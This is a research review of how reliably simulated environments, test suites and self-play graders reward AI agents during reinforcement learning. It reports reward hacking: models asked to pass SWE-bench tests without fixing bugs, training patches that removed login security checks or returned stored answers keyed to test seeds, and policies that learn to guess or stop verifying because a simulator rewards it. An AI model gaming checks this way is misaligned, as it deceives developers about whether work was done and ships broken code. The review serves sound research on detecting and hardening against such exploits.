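In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured directly how accurately models simulate software. They had an agent use tools in code-run environments and recorded each call, the tool's response, and the database before and after. From these records they selected 400 calls across 167 environments.

A model acting as the simulator receives the initial database, the call and the tool's code. It must predict the response and list every change to the database. A program applies those changes and compares the resulting database with the recorded one. The benchmark scores the response and the final database separately, and each must match exactly.

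Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning. The models predicted the final database correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for a single change and was at most 4% for five changes.

One tool call verified a one-time password and made five changes to the database. Six of the seven models predicted the tool's response exactly, but none predicted the database correctly. All seven missed a timestamp that came from the computer's clock, which no simulator could have predicted. An invented time would usually not harm an agent, so exact matching understates how well the simulators would work in practice. However, four models also failed to record that verification had succeeded, and a later step could depend on that record.

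An agent cannot detect this kind of error when it happens, because the response looks right. When a call involved at least three changes and the predicted database was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right response 50% to 64% of the time.

The benchmark also makes the simulator's task easier than usual. In training, a simulator often has neither the complete database nor the tool's code, so it has to reconstruct the current state from the conversation, and its mistakes can accumulate. Even if it got each change right 72% of the time, its chance of getting four independent changes right would be only 27%.

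These results look much worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose step-by-step simulator matched a reference execution 97.1% of the time. But the two experiments used different measures and sampled different actions. Most steps on a website don't change the database, while three-quarters of the EnvSimBench calls do.

### Why training in a simulator can still help

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Simia, a framework that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the tools and decide whether the agent succeeded. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on simulated attempts at office tasks. They then trained it with GRPO on tasks involving one application, either in the simulator or in the OfficeBench benchmark's real software environment, and tested it on real tasks involving two or three applications.

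| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Plus GRPO in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Plus GRPO in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in the simulator worked better than training in the real environment, which is surprising given the error rates in EnvSimBench. Li and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's feedback. The real software gave short, fixed error messages, while o4-mini's messages explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which helped the agent correct itself and earn a reward. A simulator can therefore be useful for training even if it doesn't accurately reproduce the real environment.

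However, the evidence for an advantage over real software is slim. Based on the reported percentages, each test probably had about 50 tasks, so the simulator's lead is two or three tasks. On τ²-bench, reinforcement learning in the simulator added only 2.7 points for this model and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues did not train in the real τ²-bench environment, which would also have required simulated customers.

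### How a policy comes to depend on a simulator's errors

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent requests a customer's profile, which the simulator does not have. The simulator invents an email address, a date of birth and a membership level to produce "a reasonable JSON response". A real database would return the stored profile, or an error if the customer did not exist.

Suppose a policy sometimes guesses an order number instead of looking it up. A real shop would reject almost every guess, but a simulator may generate an order that fits the request. If the model simulating the shop also assigns the reward, it will probably accept the result. Suppose guessing is rewarded 90% of the time and looking up the number only 70%, because the extra steps give the simulator more chances to contradict itself. If half the attempts guess, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation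 is 0.4. Under GRPO, guessing then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.4 = +0.25, and looking up the number has −0.25, so training makes guessing more common.

A policy could also learn to stop checking its own work if the simulator often confirms changes but fails to preserve them. An agent that rereads the record will then find a contradiction and may lose the reward, a risk it avoids by accepting the confirmation.

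A policy can learn to exploit bugs in code-run environments too, perhaps more easily, because the same action triggers the bug every time. But that consistency lets a developer reproduce the bug, fix the code and rerun the affected attempts.

Li et al. and Wang et al. compare final scores, which cannot show whether a policy learned habits like these. A developer could test for them by rebuilding a few of the simulated environments in code, starting both versions from the same records, and replaying rewarded attempts in the coded versions. If attempts from late in training succeed there less often than attempts from the start, the policy is probably learning the simulator's mistakes.

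## Do the tests in these environments reject wrong solutions?

An environment can run without faults and still reward wrong solutions, because tests check only some of what a correct program must do. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests, but it wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year.

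Many programming environments come from real software projects. The agent receives the project's code and a bug report, called the issue, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests, which the agent cannot see, usually come from the developers who fixed the bug, and their fix is called the gold solution. Builders of these environments normally check that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the gold solution. This check shows that a correct fix can earn the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not show that the tests accept every correct fix or reject every wrong one.

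### Comparing a patch with the gold solution

Differential testing runs a candidate and the gold solution on the same additional inputs and compares the results. In the leap-year example, the input 1900 would reveal the error. The gold solution supplies the right answers, but the tester still has to find inputs on which the two programs differ.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, automated the search with a tool called PatchDiff. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, then gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. Running the test on both versions confirms or refutes the difference.

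In one case, a mathematics library wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. A coding agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, and it passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The gold solution correctly raised an error, but the agent's version accepted the point.

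Wang and colleagues tested passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real Python projects, and found that 29.6% behaved differently from the gold solution. A difference is not always an error, because an issue may allow several reasonable behaviours. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them to be certainly wrong.

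### One set of tests, two attackers

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used differential testing to measure how easily a model could pass tests without fixing the bug. The audit's November version covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects. The attacking model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold solution, and had to propose up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue.

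A text comparison then removed passing patches that were identical to the gold solution apart from formatting. To compare the behavior of the rest with the gold solution's, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue described. The script ran twice on the gold solution, to exclude inputs whose results vary by chance, and once on each patch.

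| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch | With a passing patch that differs from the gold solution | With a difference on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold excerpt (average of three runs) | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so a rate like 22.4% depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A test suite that accepts few wrong solutions from today's policy may accept many more from a stronger one. The last row is closer to training, where the policy does not see the gold solution, but unlike the attacker, a policy in training is not told to cheat.

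Comparing patches with the gold fix changed the results considerably. For three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 passed, its only passing patches were the gold fix. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 returned the gold fix in 31% of its passing "exploits", either because it remembered the fix or because repairing the bug was the shortest way to pass the tests.

Some of the differing patches may be acceptable alternatives. Counting only patches that a human reader labelled as hacks lowers Sonnet 4's rate from 22.4% to 16.3%. Nobody read the differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the stricter figure of 21.8% is useful alongside the 57.8%.

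Rajan also checked whether other models did better on the tasks with weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, success was 28.6 points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run than on other tasks of similar difficulty. All 28 were among the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all, and those 32 showed almost the same gap, 27.1 points. Most of the difference therefore came from some tasks being easier to pass, rather than from weak tests. When Rajan pooled the three runs, a modest effect of weak tests remained.

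### Wrong fixes in released training data

Attacks show what can pass the tests, but not how often an agent that is trying to solve the task gets credit for a wrong fix. To measure this, Rajan examined 5,016 recorded attempts that researchers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Those researchers had kept an attempt only if its patch passed the tests.

The audit compared the gold solution with one non-identical patch per task, across 12 repositories. Of the 873 patches with a usable result, 60.7% behaved differently from the gold solution on some input, and 19.4% (169 patches) differed on a case that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless, for example because they only changed the order of the output, and 18 as unclear.

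Most of these attempts would look like ordinary work in a training log. For example, one patch removed security checks from a login service, and another made a program load only 400 of its 589 components. An exception was a patch that identified the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers. In 15 of the harmless cases, the gold solution was at fault, because the patch more closely followed the issue that a language model had written.

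A second model, which did not see the first review, agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes were wrong and identified 32 more. The rate is 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The same procedure gave 5.4% for 485 attempts from R2E-Gym, another public collection, and 2.3% for 384 attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a newer one.

These estimates come from one author, and no person labelled any of the training cases. Claude models wrote the test inputs and did all the reviews, so both steps may have missed the same errors. The 12 repositories were not a random sample. The figures are better evidence that wrong fixes get into training data than of how many do.

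Different definitions of a wrong fix can also produce very different rates. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models (0.9%) as wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The audits covered different models and attempts, and they also used different standards of proof. TestJack counted an attempt as wrong if it failed a newly generated test that the gold solution passed. Rajan required a difference on a stated requirement and the agreement of three model reviews.

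### New tests can be wrong too

A model can write new tests to catch a wrong patch that the existing tests accept, but these tests can also reject correct solutions. In Rajan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 such tests, of which 105 ran and gave a clear result on the gold solution. The gold solution failed 65 of those 105 tests (61.9%). Some of the faulty tests imported code from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

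Adding such a test to an environment would do more harm than the false positive it removes, because the checker would then reject the known correct solution and probably every other correct one.

Rajan's repair procedure checks each new test by inserting it into the project's test file, applying the gold solution and running the test. If the test fails, the procedure discards it and requests another. A test that passes this check can still accept an incorrect patch.

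An LLM judge decided whether each new test would reject the wrong patch. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests on both the gold solution and the wrong patch, only 31 were right. In 14 cases the gold solution failed the test, and in 16 the wrong patch passed it. Even with the gate, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong. Without it, the judge rated 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as fully repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The audit's first version, from June, relied on these judgments and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey.

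It is better to check that each new test passes on the gold solution and fails on the wrong patch. With this rule and newer models, the November audit produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data. Specialised training can also help. *ExecCritic* (2026), which describes a system for writing tests and repairing code, reports that reinforcement learning raised its test-writing model's success rate by 22.6 points, to 62.2%, where success meant distinguishing the original code from the gold solution.

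Both checks use only one correct solution, so a new test may still reject other correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues examined this problem in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from real projects. They had two models inspect each test for requirements that the issue did not mention, then write a reasonable alternative fix and run the test on it. By this method, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. One typical fault was a test that called an internal function by a name the agent could not have known.

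### Hardening a verifier with a weaker model

Developers want to secure an environment before using it to train a model that may be better at exploiting it than any existing one. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a weaker model could secure the environment. The procedure first moves the grading into a separate environment that the agent cannot modify. Then, for up to 15 rounds, one copy of the weaker model looks for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and another repairs the verifier.

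Each repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer must confirm that the repair does not change the task, known legitimate solutions must still pass, and a model starting afresh must still be able to solve the task. The last two checks cover more than the gold solution, so they are more likely to catch repairs that reject other valid solutions.

The researchers used GPT-5.6-Luna to harden 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They then asked Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, both to cheat on the tasks and to solve them honestly.

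| Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks | Before | After hardening | After hardening without the three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, verifier code hidden | 69.9% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded, verifier code visible | 99.3% | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 91.2% | 71.2% |

Without the checks, the attack rates fell a little further, but about a fifth of honest attempts that would have passed now failed. A developer who looked only at attack rates would have preferred this worse verifier. Even with the checks, attacks on hardened tasks succeeded 63.1% of the time when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code.

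On 155 machine-generated tasks from the SETA collection, hardening reduced the rate of successful attacks from 90.1% to 35.1% when the code was hidden. The honest pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. GPT-5.6-Sol decided which passing attempts were cheating, so these rates also depend on its judgment. Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy on the hardened environments, so the effect on learning is unknown.

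Attacks also miss weaknesses that no attacker thinks to exploit. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as rescaling the numbers or replacing them with invalid values, and ran them through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, even though the audit's earlier attacks had failed against all five. This method, called mutation testing, doesn't need a language model to produce the wrong answers.

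### A training experiment with leaky tests

None of these audits measured whether leaky tests produce a worse model. Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and preregistered the main comparison and its success criterion before collecting the data.

The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and its extended version, MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 exercises in two sets of five runs, each 400 steps long. The sets differed only in their reward, which came from the original tests in one set and from the additional tests alone in the other. Zhang then used the additional tests to score all the models on 292 exercises not used in training.

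Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the additional ones. On the held-out exercises, however, the models trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The original tests therefore met the preregistered criterion for being no worse, which required the data to rule out a loss of 1.5 points or more.

The leak may still have lowered held-out scores. Training raised them by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on the other benchmark, so even a loss of 0.7 points would be a substantial part of the gain. The additional tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that only 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests or invalid inputs.

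Exploitation did not grow during training, with about 15% of rewarded attempts failing the additional tests both early and late. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and on the exercise with the largest leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The policy was being rewarded for its ordinary mistakes and had not learned a particular way to exploit the tests. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, although the test could have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

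GRPO helps explain this, because a wrong program that passes gets no more advantage than a correct one in the same group. Wrong programs received all the positive advantage in only 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed.

### When leaks matter

The same mistake seldom earns a reward in more than one exercise, which probably limited the damage in the MBPP experiment. The exploitable errors described earlier worked on many prompts, so each success made the same behaviour more likely on all of them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction between wrong solutions that pass because the tests cover too little and reward hacking, such as finding the published fix online. An agent that learns to look up published fixes can do so on every task that has one.

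Two larger experiments on real software projects reached different conclusions about the effect of ordinary leaks, where tests accept some wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 SWE-Gym tasks, with and without new tests that caught about a quarter of the known wrong patches. Across three runs with the new tests and three without, they detected no difference in performance on held-out tasks. The new tests lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. But when the researchers used the new tests to regrade patches from the model trained without them, its reward fell by about as much, so the two models were probably behaving alike.

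Stronger tests did help in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An automated audit found that 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, or 30%, gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. *Arctic-SWE* strengthened tests in this group and compared training with the old and new versions. The model trained with the stronger tests did better on held-out tasks, although it appeared to master its training tasks less well. Each result comes from a single run, so part of the gap could be chance. The result may also differ from the SWE-Gym result because of how much the tests improved. The SWE-Gym researchers added tests to only 143 of their 512 tasks and still missed most of the wrong patches.

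Correcting false negatives had a clearer benefit in SWE-Gym. Zhang and colleagues repaired or removed tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, then compared training sets of equal size and similar difficulty. Training on the audited set raised held-out scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Stricter tests could therefore hurt training more than they help if they also reject valid solutions.

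Even a harmless leak distorts measurement. In the MBPP experiment, a developer comparing training rewards would have credited the leaky tests with 8.37 points of progress that did not exist. Zhang predicted where this false credit would appear by sampling 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. The predicted and actual leaks had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. The prediction worked because these policies kept making their original mistakes. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false credit.

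## How varied are machine-made tasks, and does variety matter?

Even when every environment works and every test is sound, a large training set may contain only a few distinct problems. A model given the same request a thousand times tends to repeat its most probable answers with small changes. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a generator of mathematics questions. Three questions, generated separately, all ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Three others can all be solved by one method. They ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible, respectively, by 3, 4 and 5; by 5, 7 and 11; or by 3, 5 and 7.

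A policy that learns this method earns a reward on every such question, so its training reward rises as though it had learned many things. Varying the request helps, but the variations may come from a small pool, like the 100 website names that Agent World Model's services are based on.

### What each measure misses

The easiest way to measure variety is to count shared words. BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and Self-BLEU averages this overlap across a set of texts. A near-duplicate rate is the share of tasks whose overlap with another task exceeds some threshold. These measures miss paraphrases, and Li and colleagues point out that the three "MATHEMATICS" questions could pass a BLEU filter.

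Text embeddings catch more paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But a task's meaning includes its story, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may get a very different list from one about cars and motorcycles, even though both lead to the same pair of equations.

Developers can also count how many tools, topics or kinds of request the tasks cover. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft models that operate a web browser. The task-generation pipeline samples a website, complexity level, phrasing style, interaction type and whether the task is solvable, and it tracks how often each value occurs. Excluding the website, there are 6 × 6 × 7 × 2 = 504 possible combinations. A set of tasks could cover all of them and still consist mostly of hotel bookings.

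Variety in wording can barely change while variety in topic falls. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a generator of programming puzzles. In one setting, Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, while the share of puzzles on the most common topic rose from 29% to 67%.

Comparing the programs that solve the tasks comes closest to comparing the skills the tasks require. But this method depends on a model correctly translating each task into a program, and many tasks, such as writing a sympathetic letter, have no such program.

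### An effective number of tasks

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, turns any measure of similarity into an effective number of distinct items. For n tasks, let K be the n × n table of similarities between them, with 1 for identical tasks and 0 for wholly different ones. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When the tasks fall into groups of identical items, and the groups have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the set. A set of 100 tasks in four groups of 25 has four eigenvalues of 0.25 and 96 zeros. The sum is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.386, and exp(1.386) = 4.

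The score also depends on how evenly tasks are spread across groups. If one group has 97 tasks and the other three have one each, the set contains four distinct problems, but its score is only 1.18. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the measure so that a developer can choose how much rare items count. Low-order versions give rare items more weight, and this set scores 3.25 at order 0.1. The infinite-order version, 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, is the most sensitive to duplicates and gives 1.03.

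The choice of similarity measure matters at least as much. Suppose an embedding model assigns tasks from different groups a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0 because they are all mathematics problems. The Vendi score for the four equal groups then falls from 4 to 1.8. The score therefore means little unless the developer also reports how the similarities were computed, and it cannot detect repeated reasoning if the similarities reflect only wording.

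### Repetition that a batch check misses

Li and colleagues studied this problem in R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics. One copy of a model writes questions, and another answers each of them several times. The question-writing copy gets the highest reward when half the answers agree, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. Its reward is reduced when a question's wording overlaps with many others in the same batch. The answering copy then trains on the questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

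The questions became more repetitive during training, even though the falling repetition penalty suggested growing variety. The penalty compared only the wording of questions within a batch, so it could not detect when the writer reused problems from earlier rounds or presented the same reasoning in a new story.

*R-Diverse* changes both comparisons. A code model first translates each question into a short Python function, with generic variable names and the question's numbers as inputs. The system then computes an embedding of the function, so that questions with the same solution procedure end up close together. It stores the embeddings of accepted questions from all earlier rounds and penalises a new question by

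0.5 × (highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × (average similarity − 0.25)

where a negative bracket counts as zero. A question with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest predecessor and 0.35 to the whole memory loses 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. That is half of the 0.5 it can earn for ideal difficulty. To limit forgetting, 30% of the answering model's training questions come from earlier rounds.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks |
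|---|---|
| None | 42.6 |
| R-Zero, 3 rounds | 49.1 |
| R-Zero, 5 rounds | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse, 3 rounds | 50.7 |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse without the memory penalty | 49.6 |
| R-Diverse without comparing solution programs | 50.5 |
| R-Diverse without old questions in training | 51.2 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 56.5. The benchmarks are independent of the generator, so the gains don't come only from learning the kinds of questions it produces most often. But most of the smaller model's gain, 6.4 of 10 points, came in the first round, before there was any history to repeat. The differences between versions of the method are also small compared with the noise. Scores on one benchmark, AIME25, were 11.7, 2.2, 6.3, 16.0 and 11.0 over the five rounds. A 14-point swing there moves the average by 2 points, about as much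 as removing the comparison of programs did.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o decide whether each new question repeated any of the three most similar earlier questions. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under *R-Diverse*. The percentages are hard to interpret because the instructions told GPT-4o to count any two problems with the same core technique as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The opposite trends are more informative, but they are not fully independent evidence, because Li and colleagues selected the earlier questions using the same embeddings that *R-Diverse* trains against.

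### Does training on more environments help?

To isolate the effect of variety, a developer could train one model on 10,000 tasks from ten environments and another on 10,000 tasks from a thousand environments, keeping the tasks equally difficult and the checks equally reliable. The developer would then test both models in environments that someone else built. Published experiments usually change several of these factors at once.

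Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. The team trained on up to 256 environments and tested on 50 others. Training on more environments consistently improved results on the held-out ones. For a given number of training steps, adding environments increases the variety of problems but not their number, because the system picks an environment at random for each new problem. However, the same people wrote the training and held-out environments in the same general style.

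Zeng and colleagues also tested on six outside benchmarks, where training on all 400 environments raised a strong 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. This supports the approach as a whole but doesn't show that variety alone caused the larger gain, because the model had already trained on the original data until it stopped improving, and the new problems also adapted to its ability.

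Their result suggests that repeated practice is not always wasted. By the standard GPT-4o applied for *R-Diverse*, nearly all problems from any one of these environments would be duplicates, but models still appear to learn something from sorting ever longer lists.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, used coding agents to generate 36 environments at about $4 each. Some have deliberately misleading rules, such as poison that restores health. The experiment compared ways of improving an agent by rewriting its prompt or code. Methods that gained about 8 points on six environments gained only about 3 across all 36. If the gain on those six stayed the same, the average gain on the other 30 was about 2 points. A gain measured on a few environments can therefore overstate the gain on a wider set. The result doesn't show whether training on more environments helps, because the model's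 weights never changed and all the tests used *AutoEnv*'s own environments and rewards.

*Fara-1.5* states that the diversity of environments matters more than the amount of data, but cites two other papers for this. Its most relevant experiment tests whether synthetic environments prepare a model for real ones. Awadallah and colleagues built replicas of four websites, including Apple's and GitHub's, and trained a model to imitate successful attempts on them. The model succeeded at 83.4% of tasks on the live sites, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on data from unrelated sites. This is a good test because the generator had no control over the real sites. But the better model's training data was both larger and more relevant, so the 10-point difference is little evidence of whether variety matters.

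### Why difficulty matters too

Varied tasks are of no use for training if the policy always or never solves them, because GRPO gives every attempt in such a group an advantage of zero. If the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10%, and 8% when p is 1% or 99%. As the policy improves, tasks that were informative become too easy.

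*RLVE* deals with this by raising the difficulty during training. Each environment starts with its easiest problems and adds a harder level once the policy correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the hardest current level. The easiest levels are dropped as harder ones are added. Compared with fixed difficulty ranges, this method kept the share of problems with mixed results highest and gave the best scores, both in the training environment and in the 50 held-out ones.

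This works because a program can make a sorting task harder by lengthening the list. A language model that writes tasks has no such setting for difficulty, so Wolf and colleagues trained the model itself. Their method, PROPEL, aims for tasks that a particular solver model gets right in one, two or three of eight attempts. The most direct way to compute the reward would be to run the solver eight times on each new task, but a single attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes.

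PROPEL runs the solver only on an initial collection of tasks. The researchers then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a task falls in the target range. During the generator's training, a frozen copy of the original generator processes each new task, and the probe's score for the copy's activations becomes the reward. Invalid tasks receive a fixed penalty. Because the copy is frozen, the generator can raise the score only by writing different tasks.

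The probes had a balanced accuracy of 59% to 66%, only slightly better than chance, but that was enough to shift what the generator wrote. Wolf and colleagues measured the results by running the solver on new tasks rather than relying on the probes' scores.

| Programming puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter solver | In the target range | Valid | On the most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 10.1% | 66.5% | 31.8% |
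| PROPEL | 20.0% | 90.9% | 73.5% |
| PROPEL with the lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 68.5% |

Part of the improvement came from the generator writing more valid puzzles, but even among valid puzzles alone, the share in the target range rose from about 15% to 22%. Training with real solver runs as the reward reached only 14.0% and used 53,700 solver attempts, compared with 22,600 for PROPEL. For a 7-billion-parameter solver, the share rose from 5.3% to 12.6%. For bugs planted in software projects that the generator had not trained on, it rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though this result comes from a single run.

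This made the puzzles less varied, and nearly three-quarters of those for the smaller solver were now about sorting and ordering. The infinite-order Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 3.1 to 1.4 when puzzles on the same topic were treated as identical and puzzles on different topics as unrelated. Using two probes recovered little of the loss. Wolf and colleagues measured the tasks against fixed solvers and did not train a solver on them, so their results do not show that a solver would learn more from these tasks.

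### When "sometimes solved" means faulty

Selecting tasks by solve rate favours ambiguous tasks and tasks with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones. A solver may get a task right a quarter of the time because the task is hard, because it has four plausible readings and the answer key matches one of them, or because the key is wrong and the solver sometimes makes the same mistake.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are ambiguous in this way, and a filter keeps only tasks solved in one to three of eight attempts. Most of the 900 sound tasks are too easy or too hard, and only 10%, or 90 tasks, pass the filter. If each ambiguous task has a 25% chance of success per attempt, it passes 79% of the time, so about 79 ambiguous tasks remain. The filter has raised the share of faulty tasks from 10% to 47%. If the generator is then trained to write tasks that pass the filter, it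 may learn to write ambiguous tasks because they are easier to produce than hard ones.

The examples in *R-Diverse* show how easily a faulty question can pass for a hard one. A question from the last round asks for a number n such that, for every divisor d of n, a certain quantity leaves a prime remainder when divided by d. No such number exists, because 1 divides every n and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime. A question from the first round requires n² to have twice as many divisors as n. This is also impossible, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. If half of a solver's attempts at such a question agree on the same wrong number, R-Zero's difficulty reward is at its maximum.

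Li and colleagues report that the untrained model answered 47.5% of the first round's questions correctly and 39.0% of the fifth round's, judged against GPT-4o's answers. They conclude that the questions became harder, but a growing share of faulty questions would also have lowered the score.

PROPEL has some protection against wrong answer keys. For mathematics, Wolf and colleagues scored a task only if two stronger models, with two attempts each, gave the same answer all four times. This probably removes many ambiguous questions, but it also removes sound questions that the stronger models find hard, and it keeps any question on which both models make the same mistake. For the programming puzzles, running the code guarantees a correct key, but the question can still be ambiguous. The solver sees five examples of a function's behaviour and a hint, then has to reproduce the function on five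 hidden inputs, and several functions may fit the examples and the hint.

A developer who selects tasks by difficulty should check a sample of the selected tasks, because their error rate can be much higher than that of the whole generated set. Trying a stronger solver also helps, because it should succeed more often on a task that is merely hard, while its answers to an ambiguous task will probably stay split among the same few interpretations.

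## What happens when one model sets, solves and grades its own tasks?

A self-play system needs a way to grade answers to the questions it sets itself. Absolute Zero (2025) finds the answers by running code, while R-Zero (2025), introduced in the previous section, uses the majority vote among the solver's own answers.

### Where the answer key comes from

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) describes how Absolute Zero trains a single model in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. The system runs the program to confirm that it works and to produce the output. As the solver, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system also runs code to check the solver's answer.

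*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rewards of both systems. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is 0 if s is 0. The proposer therefore receives 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and nothing for a task the solver always gets right.

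R-Zero has no program to run, so the solver's most common answer becomes the label. If a share a of the answers match it, the question writer earns

1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

minus the penalty for repetition. The solver then earns 1 for each response that matches the label and 0 for any other.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero train without human-written questions or answers, but both still receive outside information. In Absolute Zero, the code interpreter supplies correct answers even when the model would have got them wrong, although it does not assess whether a puzzle is worth solving. R-Zero's software extracts answers, checks formats and compares wording, but does not verify that an answer is right. Both systems also start from models trained on human text. Researchers add more outside information if they keep the training round with the best benchmark score, because people wrote the benchmark's answers.

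### Right rewards from a wrong label

Suppose R-Zero's solver answers a question eight times and is wrong every time. Three of its answers are 12, and the other five are all different. The label is then 12, the most common answer. The three matching answers wrongly get a reward of 1, but the other five correctly get 0, so five of the eight rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

Over a whole training set, the difference between label accuracy and reward accuracy can be much larger. Suppose the label is right for 37% of questions. For the other 63%, no response is correct and the label matches 13% of responses, so the remaining 87% are correctly marked wrong. The share of correct rewards is then 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 ≈ 92%.

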